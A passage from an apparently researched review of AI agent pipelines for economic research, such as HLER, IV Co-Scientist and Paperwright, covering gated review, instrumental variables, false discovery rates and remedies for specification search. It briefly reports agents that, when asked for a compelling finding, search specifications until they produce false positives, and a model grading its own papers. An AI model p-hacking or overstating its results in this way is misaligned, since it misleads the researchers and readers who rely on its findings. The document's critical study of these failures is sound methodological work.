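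Agents then choose the analysis, run it and write the paper. A reviewer agent scores the draft from 1 to 10 on criteria such as novelty, clarity and the credibility of the identification strategy, and can send it back for more tests. At the second human gate, the researcher decides whether the paper is good enough to release.

Zhu and Wang ran the pipeline 14 times on three datasets: a Chinese health and nutrition survey, historical Chinese population records, and UK Biobank, a large collection of medical and social data. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. For comparison, the researchers had the same model propose questions given only a dataset's name and a broad description of the field. Two people judged whether each question was feasible, meaning that the variables existed, the design suited the data, and HLER could run the method.

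| | With the data inspection | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions proposed | 79 | 82 |
| Feasible | 69 (87%) | 34 (41%) |
| Needed a variable that the dataset lacks | 4 | 20 |
| Needed a design that doesn't suit the data | 6 | 17 |
| Failed for another reason | 0 | 11 |

Inspecting the data cut the share of infeasible questions from 59 to 13 percent, but the baseline was weak, since few economists would plan a study from a dataset's name alone. Even with the full list of variables, the model proposed four questions that needed variables missing from the list.

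Zhu and Wang removed the list of variables and the statistics together, so their comparison can't separate their effects. This matters because the statistics include correlations. An agent that has seen them can propose a question whose answer is already visible, and HLER then tests that question on the same dataset. Zhu and Wang don't describe holding out any data for the test.

Twelve of the 14 runs produced a finished paper. The other two stopped when a statistical model failed to converge on small subsamples, and the system logged the error so that the researcher could adjust the sample and try again. A run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost between $0.80 and $1.50 in model fees.

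### A feasible question with a weak design

In the run that Zhu and Wang describe most fully, the researcher asked for a labour economics topic about rural women in China. HLER proposed eight questions, seven of them feasible. The researcher chose the top-ranked question, whether more education reduces the occupational gender gap among rural women.

A gender gap is a difference between women and men, so a sample of women alone can't measure it. Zhu and Wang describe the main regression as relating a person's education to their type of job, but don't explain how this measures a gap.

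The regression also used individual fixed effects, so it compared each person only with themselves in other survey years. This removes the influence of anything constant, such as where someone grew up. But most adults have finished their schooling, and people whose education never changes between surveys add nothing to the estimate of education's effect. The estimate therefore depends on people who were still studying or whose recorded education changed for another reason, such as a recording error. The number of observations that contribute to it could be far smaller than the sample's 19,466.

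The reviewer agent raised concerns about identification and reverse causality, and asked for extra analyses and a clearer discussion of the assumptions behind the fixed effects. Over three rounds of revision, the paper grew from 5,563 to 7,282 words and its identification score rose from 3.2 to 5.8. More tests and better explanations can make a paper's weaknesses clearer, but they can't make up for changes in schooling that the survey didn't record.

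Scores rose in the other runs too. The average overall score across the 12 finished papers rose from 4.8 for the first draft to 6.3 for the last, with the biggest gain in clarity. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that this evaluation is circular, because the same language model wrote and scored the papers, and that human reviewers or a different model would provide stronger evidence.

### Where to put a human gate

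HLER requires human judgment when the research question is chosen and again at the end. In between, an agent chooses the identification strategy, the sample and the control variables. The researcher can reject a bad design at the end, but by then a finished manuscript has been built on it.

The first gate also leaves a record of every question the system proposed, including those nobody pursued, and HLER logs earlier versions of the analysis. Zhu and Wang warn that a researcher who tests many questions and reports only the significant one is still p-hacking, and say that their system doesn't solve this problem. At their prices, a search of 100 runs would cost at most about $150.

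Later in the year, *pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) set out explicit principles for placing gates. The system helps economists build theoretical models, so it works with assumptions and proofs, not data. It has human gates and nine automated ones, each of which looks for a particular kind of fault. A pass means only that the gate didn't find that fault. Zhu and colleagues reason that a language model acting as a checker is prone to the same errors it is looking for, so it can diagnose a problem but shouldn't certify that a result is correct.

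They also argue that human attention is scarce and should go to the decisions that would be hardest to reverse if wrong. Their system can't continue until the researcher has settled on the equilibrium concept (the model's definition of a stable outcome), because every later result depends on it.

Two evaluators compared papers from this system with papers from ordinary use of the same model on five tasks, without knowing which was which. They preferred the gated version in four. The gated papers averaged 3.10 for usefulness, compared with 2.60 for the ungated papers, and 1.16 for severity of faults, compared with 1.58. In a task about nutrition labels, one check rejected a false premise that the market was a monopoly, and another led to the revision of a false claim about who would gain. In the one task where the evaluators preferred the ungated paper, the gated system had oversimplified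 the economics and left important formal errors in place. Five tasks are too few to show how often gates help, but readers can see from the record of each stage which gates helped in these cases.

Every later step in an empirical pipeline depends on the identification strategy. By Zhu and colleagues' reasoning, a pipeline such as HLER most needs a person at that step, but HLER has no gate there.

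### Proposing instruments

HLER can run difference-in-differences, but it doesn't yet support instrumental variables. Instruments are hard to automate because most of the argument for one comes from outside the data. An instrument must meet the exclusion restriction, be related to the supposed cause (relevance), and be unrelated to hidden factors that affect both the cause and the outcome (independence). Researchers can test only relevance directly, usually with an F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instrument predicts the supposed cause. They usually treat values above 10 as strong.

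*IV Co-Scientist* (Sheth, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of finding instrumental variables among language-model agents. Given a cause and an outcome, one agent proposes five instruments and another lists five confounders, the hidden factors that might affect both. One critic then decides whether each instrument satisfies the exclusion restriction, and a second decides whether it is independent of the listed confounders. The system keeps an instrument only if both critics approve.

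The researchers first tested whether the agents could find instruments already known in the literature, using five pairs of variables such as schooling and wages. A language model scored how conceptually similar each proposal was to the known instrument, with 1 as a perfect match. OpenAI's GPT-4o received 1.00 for schooling and wages, 1.00 for military service and earnings, and 0.74 for migration and wages.

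High scores on this test could come from reasoning or from recall. The schooling pair comes from a study of quarter of birth, the instrument Angrist and Krueger made famous. Textbooks have repeated that example for decades, so a model can reproduce it without working out why it might be valid.

A second test helps to separate the two. Sheth and colleagues took five pairs for which economists had used an instrument and later criticised it. In four of them the instrument was rain, which researchers had used to study the effects of national income, church attendance, voter turnout and protests. If rain affects all four, researchers who use it as an instrument for one have to explain why the others don't also influence the outcome. For example, a dry year may reduce farm incomes, but dry days may also bring more people onto the streets, and both could affect conflict. Sheth and colleagues cite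 a 2024 article by Jonathan Mellon that identifies 194 potential violations of this kind in studies that use weather.

GPT-4o still proposed the discredited instrument for four of the five pairs, and o3-mini, QwQ and the larger of two Llama models proposed it for all five. The smaller Llama model proposed it for only two, but it had also been the worst at finding the accepted instruments in most of the earlier tests. This looks more like recall than reasoning, since the models that were better at finding the accepted instruments also proposed the discredited one more often. These are old models, and a current one might avoid rain, but it could also do that by recall, because the criticism is now in the literature.

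Sheth and colleagues then gave the critics the discredited instruments directly, and report that the critics often caught them. Their table is hard to interpret because its headings and caption conflict. Nine of the 25 results are 1s. The headings mark low values as better, which would mean that the critics caught 16 and missed nine, but the caption describes a 1 as a success, which would mean that they caught only nine.

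### Agreement between instruments

The full system looks for new instruments in Gapminder, a collection of more than 500 economic, social and health indicators for countries over time. It starts with pairs of variables that have a correlation above 0.7. Agents select the pairs that a policymaker might care about and decide which variable is the cause, with help from a statistical test of whether past values of one predict the other. The proposer then suggests instruments, the critics screen them, and another agent looks for a variable in the dataset to represent each one.

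Nobody knows the true effects for these pairs, so Sheth and colleagues devised a test based on agreement. They estimate the effect twice, with two of the proposed instruments, and measure the gap between the estimates. Then they do the same with two variables picked at random:

consistency = gap with proposed instruments / gap with random variables

A score below 1 means the proposed instruments agree better than random ones. Across five pairs and five models, the scores ranged from 0.505 to 0.581, so the proposed instruments disagreed roughly half as much as random ones.

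An appendix to *IV Co-Scientist* contains a formula that shows the weakness of this test. For two instruments, the expected squared gap between their estimates is:

variance of estimate 1 + variance of estimate 2 + (bias 1 − bias 2)²

Comparing estimates from two instruments can reveal bias only if their biases differ. If the true effect is 2 and both instruments are invalid in a way that adds 3 to the estimate, both give 5 and agree perfectly. Two invalid instruments can easily have similar biases if a model chose them by the same reasoning. Valid instruments can also disagree, since each estimates the effect for the people whose behaviour it changes, and those may be different people.

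Random variables are also an easy baseline to beat. Many of them will be weak instruments, meaning they barely predict the supposed cause, and weak instruments give erratic estimates. A proposed instrument that predicts the cause will usually give steadier estimates, whether or not it satisfies the exclusion restriction.

For example, GPT-4o proposed instruments for the effect of income on carbon emissions that included a country's industrial or resource endowments, and its critics accepted them. A country with a lot of coal may be richer because of it, but it may also burn more coal at any given income, which would violate the exclusion restriction. GPT-4o's instruments for this pair still passed both tests, with an F-statistic of 17.52 and a consistency score of 0.524.

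Sheth and colleagues also asked an expert to assess the system's choices. The expert found the critics' reasoning generally sound, but noticed that the accepted instruments were often no more valid than the rejected ones, only broader and less debated. The rejected instruments tended to have well-known criticisms, but an instrument can lack published criticism simply because nobody has examined it.

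### Paperwright and the data-centre paper

Jason Furman's *AI-Generated Economics Papers* describes Paperwright, a system with no steps that require human approval. Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, built it in August 2026 to see how far a model could get with almost no human help. A person types a topic, often a single line, and Claude does the rest. In the podcast interview *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), host Scott Wallsten says that Furman typed one sentence about Britain's minimum wage increase that morning and had a 90-page paper three hours later.

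Paperwright uses automated checks where HLER uses people. It writes and timestamps its analysis plan before it has any results, which makes it harder to change the analysis quietly or to fit a theory to the findings. After drafting the paper, it simulates peer review with blind referees. It also checks every number, quotation and citation against its source, and doesn't release a paper containing a number it can't trace.

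One of the five papers that Furman has posted shows the benefit of the time-stamped plan. The paper is about who buys new US government debt and how this affects interest rates. Its planned test relied on surprises in the Treasury's borrowing announcements, but the Treasury had released the news in earlier guidance. The test therefore failed the relevance condition, and the paper reports the failure in full. A researcher with no plan on record could have dropped the test without anyone knowing.

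Even with a time stamp, though, Claude might have had a good idea of what a test would find before it wrote the plan if its training text included earlier studies of the same public data.

The data-centre paper, dated 2 October 2026, shows how the other checks work. It examines whether a county's first data centre raises local electricity prices, a causal question with obvious political interest. Furman publishes the prompt, which takes about 200 words to specify the question, the source of the price data, the comparison with counties that don't yet have a data centre, and the statistical estimators. It also suggests dating each opening from air-pollution permits for backup diesel generators. The hypothesis and most of the identification strategy therefore came from the prompt, so this paper is better evidence that Paperwright can carry out a design than that it can choose one.

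Paperwright found permits that dated the first data centre in each of 182 counties between 2001 and 2024. It then used a form of difference-in-differences suited to counties that get their first data centre in different years. An older method makes some of its comparisons with counties that already have a data centre, which can distort the estimate if prices there are still adjusting. The prompt specified two newer estimators that avoid this problem, with the older one as a benchmark.

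Over the six years after an opening, residential prices changed by −0.4 log points, with a standard error of 0.7. At this size, a log point is about 1 percent. The usual 95 percent interval would be −1.8 to +1.0. Paperwright also gives a more cautious range, from about −5 to +4.5. For a household paying $150 a month, that range means paying between about $7 less and $7 more a month. The paper's finding of "no detectable change" is therefore consistent with an increase that many families would notice.

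Using counties as the unit causes a further problem, because a utility often serves many counties and spreads its costs across them. Suppose a data centre raises prices by 4 percent throughout a utility's territory, and the same utility serves the comparison county. Prices rise by 4 percent in both counties, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero. A paper could make this error even if every number in it were traceable and every calculation correct.

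Furman's summary lists two items still open after two rounds of simulated review: a main estimate based on utilities, and the amount of electricity each data centre uses, which public records don't contain. Paperwright finished the paper without resolving either. An unattended system can disclose such weaknesses, but a person still has to decide whether they are serious enough to withhold the paper.

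EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, provides a rough outside comparison. Its *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026) concludes that data centres caused average retail rates to fall modestly between 2015 and 2024. It warns that data centres may choose places where electricity is cheap, which could hide a price increase, and uses a statistical method intended to correct for this. A modest fall lies within Paperwright's cautious range, but that range is wide enough to include a modest increase too, and the two studies cover different periods and measure different prices.

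*AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026) calls the posted papers "remarkably competent given how little human effort was involved", though not good enough to earn a young economist tenure. Furman told Irwin that output from a system with fact-checking agents is "completely reliable", but his website warns that nobody has verified or edited the papers and that they may contain mistakes. These statements can both be true if "reliable" refers to facts. Paperwright can trace −0.4 to a line of regression output, but that line can't establish whether the data centre had no effect or the comparison counties were affected too.

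### What a builder can measure

A single successful run proves that software can turn a prompt into a complete paper. Builders are also well placed to measure cost and time, and to find where their systems fail. Zhu and Wang, for example, traced both of their incomplete runs to the same statistical step, so the next builder knows what to fix.

The rate of true causal claims is much harder to measure. One obstacle is the number of papers. If outside experts somehow established that n randomly chosen papers were all correct, the highest error rate still compatible with that result at the usual 95 percent level would be:

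highest error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five papers this is 45 percent, and for 12 it is 22 percent. Furman has posted five papers and HLER completed 12, but nobody has established that all the papers in either group are correct. The sample is also less informative when a builder chooses which papers to publish, since these may be better or harder than average.

The larger obstacle is that the experts would need to know the right answers. Novy-Marx and Velikov's 380 papers don't help, because more papers can't show which of four theories is true. A pipeline's builder could repeat LaLonde's 1986 comparison with experimental results, using the pipeline in place of the standard statistical methods. The test would need experiments that were not in the model's training data, or a high score might again reflect recall.

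## The arguments for and against cheap hypotheses

A run of HLER costs at most about $1.50 and takes less than half an hour, so a researcher can test nearly every hypothesis a model proposes instead of only the few that seem worth months of work. Supporters hope this will fill large gaps in what social scientists know. Critics expect it to produce false findings faster than anyone can check them. Neither side has a reliable count of true causal claims, so the argument is largely theoretical.

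### What cheap testing could add

Governments change taxes, benefits and regulations all the time, and nobody evaluates most of these changes. A good evaluation can take an economist years, so researchers concentrate on prominent policies and those with convenient data. They may never study a county's change to its bus fares or eviction rules. If an evaluation costs a few dollars, someone can attempt one for every such change. Even a rough estimate could help an official who would otherwise be guessing, provided the official knows how rough it is.

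Researchers also tend to study what someone has already measured. Language models can turn case notes, speeches and photographs into data, so researchers can study questions that no existing variable covers.

Coding agents could also help researchers check existing work. Brookings' *The train has left the station*, a commentary by social scientists who use these agents, suggests that researchers could run robustness checks they would once have skipped and replicate each other's work more easily. Such checks have found that many published results are fragile. Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research*, re-analysed 110 articles from leading journals, and 72 percent of the statistically significant estimates remained significant. A smaller project, described in Marginal Revolution's *The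 robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025), covered 17 non-experimental papers from a top economics journal. On average, 51 percent of the robustness tests were significant, with a range of 0 to 93 percent across papers. Surveyed economists had expected the papers to do better.

Supporters also argue that machines can keep better records. People rarely write down every regression they tried and dropped, but software can save each prompt, script and result automatically.

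### The arithmetic of false discoveries

The main argument against cheap hypotheses is that more tests produce more false positives. How much this matters depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, a the chance that a false hypothesis gives a positive result, and w the power, which is the chance that a true one does. Then:

false discovery rate = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + wp]

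Suppose a pipeline tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5 percent are true. With the usual 0.05 significance threshold and a power of 0.8, it finds on average 40 of the 50 true effects. It also reports 5 percent of the 950 false hypotheses, or 47.5 on average, so most of its findings are false. The table shows how this changes if the pipeline searches for significant results, or if a reviewer screens the findings of a pipeline that doesn't search.

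| | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test per hypothesis | 40 | 47.5 | 54% |
| Searching raises a to 0.25 | 40 | 237.5 | 86% |
| One test, then a reviewer who rejects 90% of false and 10% of true findings | 36 | 4.75 | 12% |
| One test, then a reviewer who rejects 50% of false and 10% of true findings | 36 | 23.75 | 40% |

A little searching is enough to raise a to 0.25. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) gives a formula for a researcher who tries one specification after another and reports the first significant result. If the tries are independent and the researcher never reports a null result, the chance of a false positive after m tries is 1 − (1 − a)^m. Starting from an a of 0.05, this chance is 23 percent after five tries and 26 percent after six. The same search would also find nearly all of the 50 true effects, but this would only lower the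 share of significant results that are false from 86 percent to 83.

A better reviewer makes a large difference, but searching can cancel much of the benefit. If the better reviewer in the table screened the pipeline that searches, 23.75 false findings would get through alongside 36 true ones. About 40 percent of the findings that passed would then be false, the same share as with the worse reviewer and no searching.

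### Where the numbers come from

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody can observe. If half the hypotheses were true, only 6 percent of the findings would be false without any review. A researcher who has time for 20 hypotheses might choose them well enough that half are true, and would then end up with an average of about eight true findings and 0.5 false ones. The machine's 40 true findings are more valuable than those eight only if someone can separate them from the 47.5 false ones.

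Pollanen suggests that 5 to 15 percent of hypotheses in exploratory social psychology are true, but treats this as an assumption. If 10 percent are true and power is 0.35, the formula implies that 56 percent of significant findings are false and that about 36 percent would replicate. A large project in 2015 found a replication rate of 36 percent in psychology. Pollanen acknowledges that other combinations of these two values would give a similar rate, so the match doesn't establish either one.

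A complete record of tests would allow a rough check without knowing p. The share of all tests that are false positives can't exceed the significance threshold, a. If a share s of all tests are significant, the false discovery rate is therefore at most a / s. For example, when 20 percent of tests are significant at the 0.05 threshold, at most 25 percent of the findings are chance results. This check is hard to apply to published research because nobody knows how many tests failed.

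Finance is a useful test of the pessimistic view, because researchers have searched share prices for patterns more thoroughly than almost any other data. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) uses data-mining experiments as a worst case for what researchers tried and didn't publish. It concludes that at least 75 percent of the claimed predictors of returns are real, and that with better data the figure is 91 percent or more. Heavy searching evidently doesn't always fill a literature with chance findings. But "true" here means that the pattern predicts returns, and Novy-Marx and Velikov's papers showed how easily a model can attach several different causes to one pattern.

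The reviewer's error rates are assumptions too. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) tested strict automated gates on simulated trading strategies, where the researchers knew which ones worked. When signals were weak, picking the best-looking strategy gave a false discovery 24 to 59 percent of the time. Where that rate was 24 percent, the gates eliminated the false discoveries but approved a strategy in only 4.7 percent of runs. With even weaker signals, they approved a strategy in 1.7 percent of runs, and 40 percent of those approvals were false, according to the results table. When signals were strong, the gates gave no benefit. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of false findings and rejects only 10 percent of true ones may therefore be hard to build.

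The supply of reviewers may also change. A reviewer who works well on ten papers a year may not be available for a hundred. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) presents a model in which researchers choose different projects when research becomes easier to produce. This changes how much science gains from an hour of reviewing, which in turn determines how many hours of reviewing journals can get.

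Replication with new data filters out chance findings more reliably. If someone retests the 87.5 findings from the first row of the table with the same threshold and power, about 32 true and 2.4 false ones will pass, so 7 percent of the findings that pass will be false. Pipelines also make this second round take little effort wherever independent data exist. But the calculation assumes that the original false positives were due to chance, and many errors in causal research have other sources.

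### Errors that accumulate and errors that persist

A pipeline has many stages at which it can go wrong. Say there are eight: reading the literature, choosing a question, finding data, defining variables, choosing a design, writing code, interpreting the results and writing the paper. If each is right 95 percent of the time, failures are independent and nobody catches any of them, the chance that a paper is free of errors is:

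0.95⁸ = 0.66

To make 95 percent of its papers free of errors, the pipeline would need each stage to be right 99.4 percent of the time.

The estimate depends on both assumptions. If checks caught half the errors at every stage, 82 percent of papers would be free of errors. If the failures weren't independent, the figure could be from 60 percent, when no paper has more than one error, to 95 percent, when the same papers fail at every stage. Some errors, such as a wrong date in the literature review, are also harmless, but an error in the identification strategy is not.

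A larger dataset won't correct that kind of error. Sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, because chance differences in who ended up in the sample average out. Bias remains however large n gets, because it shifts the average in one direction.

In the invented minimum-wage example, the estimate was +1 point, but the true effect was zero if the treated region was already gaining 1 point more than its neighbour. Suppose a researcher surveys the same number of teenagers in each region, before and after the change, and tests whether the effect differs from zero.

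| Teenagers in each of the four groups | Typical sampling error | Chance of a "significant" effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 2.0 points | 8% |
| 24,000 | 0.63 points | 35% |
| 240,000 | 0.2 points | 99.9% |

The last column would be 5 percent in every row if the design were valid. Under this design, collecting more data makes the researcher more certain of an effect that doesn't exist. Pollanen proves a general version of this result for studies whose bias favours the hypothesis and doesn't shrink as the data grow. In the limit, a and w both approach 1, so every hypothesis passes and the false discovery rate equals the share of hypotheses that are false, which is 95 percent in the example with 1,000 hypotheses.

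Better measurement or a better design can remove the bias, and then the result no longer applies. But cheap computing encourages researchers to use very large administrative datasets, where even a small bias can be many times the sampling error.

### Which questions get asked

Alizadeh and colleagues raise an objection that would hold even if every finding were true. Social scientists disagree about theories and about what their measures mean, and several theories often fit the same evidence. Alizadeh and colleagues call this epistemic pluralism, and worry about using systems trained to find a single best answer. For example, researchers studying whether a sentencing algorithm is fair have to choose a definition of fairness. One definition requires a given risk score to mean the same thing for every group, and another requires equal error rates across groups. The two can conflict, and choosing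 between them depends on whose harms matter most. If a pipeline selects one definition and computes it correctly, the result still rests on an undisclosed moral choice.

If many researchers use the same few models, they may all define a concept the same way. Alizadeh and colleagues would like an agent that presents the competing definitions side by side, though they say nobody has yet tested one in social science.

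They also cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI tools published more and were cited more, but collectively covered a narrower range of topics, concentrated where data were plentiful. This doesn't prove that the tools caused the narrowing, since scientists in data-rich fields had more reason to adopt them. But it gives some reason to doubt that machines will study whatever people have neglected. HLER, for example, generates questions to suit a dataset's existing variables, which favours whatever someone has already measured. Such a pipeline could cover thousands of neglected policies without examining any outcomes that nobody records.

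Crowding also causes a statistical problem. Brookings describes hundreds of researchers using agents on the same dataset, and calls the likely result "collective p-hacking". If 200 researchers each test one false hypothesis, about ten will find a significant result at the 5% level. Each can truthfully report running a single test, so no individual record will show that 200 were run.

### Plans, logs and replays

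The traditional remedy for specification search is preregistration, in which researchers publish a time-stamped analysis plan before they see the results. If they follow the plan, the false positive rate a returns to 0.05. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, this lowers the share of false findings from 86 to 54 percent. Preregistration can't lower it further, because it doesn't make the hypotheses any more likely to be true. It doesn't help with bias either, since a researcher can preregister a bad design.

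A preregistered plan is also useless if nobody reads it. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites an analysis of 201 articles, only 14 percent of which had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration. Software could easily compare the plan with the paper. Hullman's deeper objection is that strictly requiring preregistration would penalise exploration. Researchers can legitimately use the same data to choose and test a hypothesis if their calculation accounts for how they chose it.

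Correcting for multiple tests requires knowing what the agent tried. *OmniScientist* (2026) presents a system whose code enforces a record of this. If a paper reports two or more p-values, it must state how many tests the system ran, including any dropped from the manuscript, and correct for all of them. If the system ran 20 tests and the smallest p-value was 0.01, a Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.2. If the other 19 tests were left out of the count, it would stay at 0.01.

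AI systems could log everything they do, but most have less complete public records. In a survey of 24 such systems, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that builders disclosed the number of attempts and how they were selected for 67 percent of the systems. They released the random seeds or execution traces needed to rerun the work for only 38 percent.

Even an unusually open log can have gaps. *Conformal Kelly* (2026), a finance paper, discloses that an agent scored about 200 versions of a trading method, but its results file has only 47 rows. The unlisted versions were quick trials within an experiment. The author defends the search on the grounds that the final test used data from a period withheld from it. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, also combines a logged search with data held back until the end. Its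 task was forecasting, and forecasts can be checked against later data. For causal claims such as Dell and Rambachan's hypotheses, held-out data can confirm only the correlation.

There is also a remedy that would be impossible with people. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, propose resetting the agent and running it again on many subsamples of the data. Suppose an agent asked about the minimum wage could study teenagers or adults, and it reported an effect on teenagers. The researchers run its final code on each subsample to see where the teenage result looks at least as strong as the original. They then replay the agent and record whether it chooses teenagers again:

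multiplier = chance of the same choice when the result looks strong / chance of the same choice overall

corrected p-value = multiplier × reported p-value

If the agent chooses teenagers 60 percent of the time when the result looks strong, but 20 percent overall, the multiplier is 3, so a reported p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.06. If the agent always chooses teenagers, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value doesn't change.

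An agent's own correction for multiple tests is less reliable, because the agent decides what to test, and therefore what to correct for, after looking at the data. In simulations without any true effect, where agents had been asked for a compelling finding, the replay test lowered the rate of false positives from 98 to about 5 percent. But it has less power than a test chosen in advance. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a real effect of 6.2 percentage points, the replay test detected it in 49.5 percent of datasets, compared with 78.8 percent for the test chosen in advance. Correcting one analysis also takes hundreds of replays, and the method assumes that the researcher writes the prompt once, without seeing any results. If the researcher keeps changing the prompt, replaying the agent won't reproduce the researcher's part of the search.

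### Robustness checks when tests are nearly free

Journals usually deal with specification search by asking authors for robustness checks. Nic Fishman, a statistician at Harvard, and Gabriel Sekeres, an economist at Cornell, wrote a 2026 working paper on how useful these checks are when running one takes almost no effort. The blogger dyb describes their model in detail in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*.

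In the model, a journal announces what evidence it will accept and keeps to that rule. The researcher has a hypothesis that may be false, moderately well supported or very strongly supported, and doesn't know which at first. She runs analyses one at a time and pays for each. She stops when another analysis no longer seems worth its cost, then shows the editor whichever results she likes, and the editor can't see the rest.

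Sekeres's *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* gives a simpler version in which tests are independent and either pass or fail. Suppose an editor asks for five passes. As in the earlier example, 5 percent of hypotheses are true, and false hypotheses pass a test 5 percent of the time and true ones 80 percent of the time.

| Tests the author can run | Chance that a false hypothesis gets five passes | Share of qualifying papers that are false |
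|---|---|---|
| 5 | almost zero | almost zero |
| 50 | 10% | 66% |
| 100 | 56% | 91% |
| 200 | 97% | 95% |

The editor sees the same five passes in every row. When tests took a lot of work, those passes were good evidence, because few authors could keep testing until they found them. With 200 tests available, nearly every false hypothesis gets five passes, so the editor learns almost nothing from them.

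Fishman and Sekeres show that requiring a result to pass more checks works better than setting a stricter p-value threshold, since authors can meet a stricter threshold by searching for longer. They find that the number of required checks has to grow roughly in line with the number of tests an author can run.

They fitted the model to 103 economics papers. Claude Code took 14 minutes for an analysis that had taken the fastest human team in a comparable project 40 hours, so they estimated that the time needed had fallen by a factor of 172. The median paper reported 50 regressions, but a journal would have to require 6,994 to keep the false discovery rate at 5 percent after that fall.

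Fishman and Sekeres use the figure of 7,000 checks to argue that counting an author's chosen checks no longer works. They don't want journals to demand that many, since no referee could read them. They propose that the author commit in advance to the whole search space, meaning a list of every reasonable combination of sample, variables and statistical method. A second model reviews the list before any analysis runs. Software then runs only what is on the list and records every result. Unlike an ordinary preregistration, which commits the author to one analysis, this commits the author to showing all of them.

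The editor then doesn't need to read everything. Sekeres shows that a few checks are informative if the editor draws them at random from the list. In the example above, if three random checks all pass, the chance that the hypothesis is false is about 0.5 percent. If an author instead runs 100 tests and chooses five that pass, the chance is 91 percent.

### Objections to the remedy

Some weaknesses concern the numbers. The factor of 172 comes from one timing of one model, and all 103 papers come from the journals of a single association. Sekeres also points out that tests of the same hypothesis are usually correlated because they share most of their data and assumptions. Three random checks therefore provide less evidence than three independent ones would, and the 0.5 percent above is too optimistic.

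It is also unclear who should decide which analyses are reasonable. If the author writes the list after learning which tests will pass, a random draw from it proves nothing. The list can also be so narrow that it leaves out choices a sceptic would want to see, or so broad that it includes analyses of a different question. Hullman objects to reading the share of passes as the probability that a claim is true, because the analyses on a list aren't a random sample of anything. If only one of ten specifications handles the data correctly, the share of passes mostly reflects the nine that don't.

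Bias is a more serious problem for causal claims. According to dyb, the model treats very strong statistical results as true, but a flawed design can produce them too. In the minimum-wage example, all 7,000 specifications could pass because they share one error, and an audit of the full list would show only that the author hadn't picked one that passed by chance.

The remedy also starts after someone has chosen the hypothesis, and this is the step that co-scientist systems make cheap. Sekeres shows that searching across hypotheses can defeat even an audit of every test. Suppose the full list of checks for one hypothesis is so demanding that a false one passes only once in 1,000 times. If a pipeline tries 1,000 false hypotheses and submits whichever does best, the chance that at least one passes is:

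1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

The submitted paper would have a complete list and an honest record of every check, so the editor would need to know about the other 999 hypotheses to catch the problem. Sekeres suggests that a fixed public registry of hypotheses, each with its own list of tests, would make the search finite. But this doesn't settle who would decide which hypotheses to register, or how researchers would change their proposals once they knew the rules.

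## How research questions are scored before anyone tests them

In the earlier example, a pipeline tested all 1,000 of its hypotheses, 50 of which were true, and 54 percent of its findings were false. It could instead score the hypotheses first and test only those with the highest scores. This lowers the percentage of false findings only if the scoring method keeps a larger share of the true hypotheses than of the false ones. The table shows three invented scoring methods. After each one, the pipeline tests every remaining hypothesis once, with the same 0.05 threshold and power of 0.8.

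| True hypotheses kept | False hypotheses kept | Hypotheses left to test | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 110 | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 54% |
| 5% | 10% | about 98 | 70% |

The method in the middle row cuts testing by nine-tenths, but its findings are no more reliable than before. The last row could describe a method that favours surprising hypotheses, if those are less often true. Researchers have built several scoring methods but mostly validated them against journal rankings or expert opinion, neither of which gives the percentages in the first two columns.

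### Predicting the journal

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models to predict which tier of journal would publish an idea. They used a fixed procedure to turn published articles from eight fields, including economics, political science and psychology, into short pitches. Each pitch gives the research question and theoretical framing but leaves out the methods, results, authors and journal. Experts had sorted each field's journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited.

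For each field, the researchers fine-tuned three existing models, which means that they trained them further, on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches labelled with the right tier. The model reads a pitch and outputs one label, and training reduces this penalty:

penalty = −log P(correct tier | pitch)

The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the correct tier a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave 0.1. Training the models for all eight fields took 72 hours of computing on a high-end chip and cost about $80 in fees.

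The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each of the four tiers, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The best model for economics chose the correct tier for 69.5 percent of pitches. In other fields, the best models' accuracy ranged from 55.0 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology.

In management, the researchers also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort the same 120 pitches.

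| Who or what sorted the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| General-purpose language models (average of 11) | 31.1% |
| Individual experts (average) | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The expert vote is based on about three ratings per pitch and excludes 31 tied pitches. The experts agreed more about which pitches were better than about their exact tiers, so some of their errors may come from using different cutoffs between "strong" and "fair".

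General-purpose models had a similar problem. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of the pitches into a single tier. They did much better when asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. A pipeline that only needs a ranking can use these comparisons, so fine-tuning may help it less than the table suggests.

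Gong and colleagues tested whether the models depended on the wording of the pitches by cutting each pitch to a brief statement of its idea. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell from 55.0 to 49.2 percent, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent, so most of its advantage depended on the longer text.

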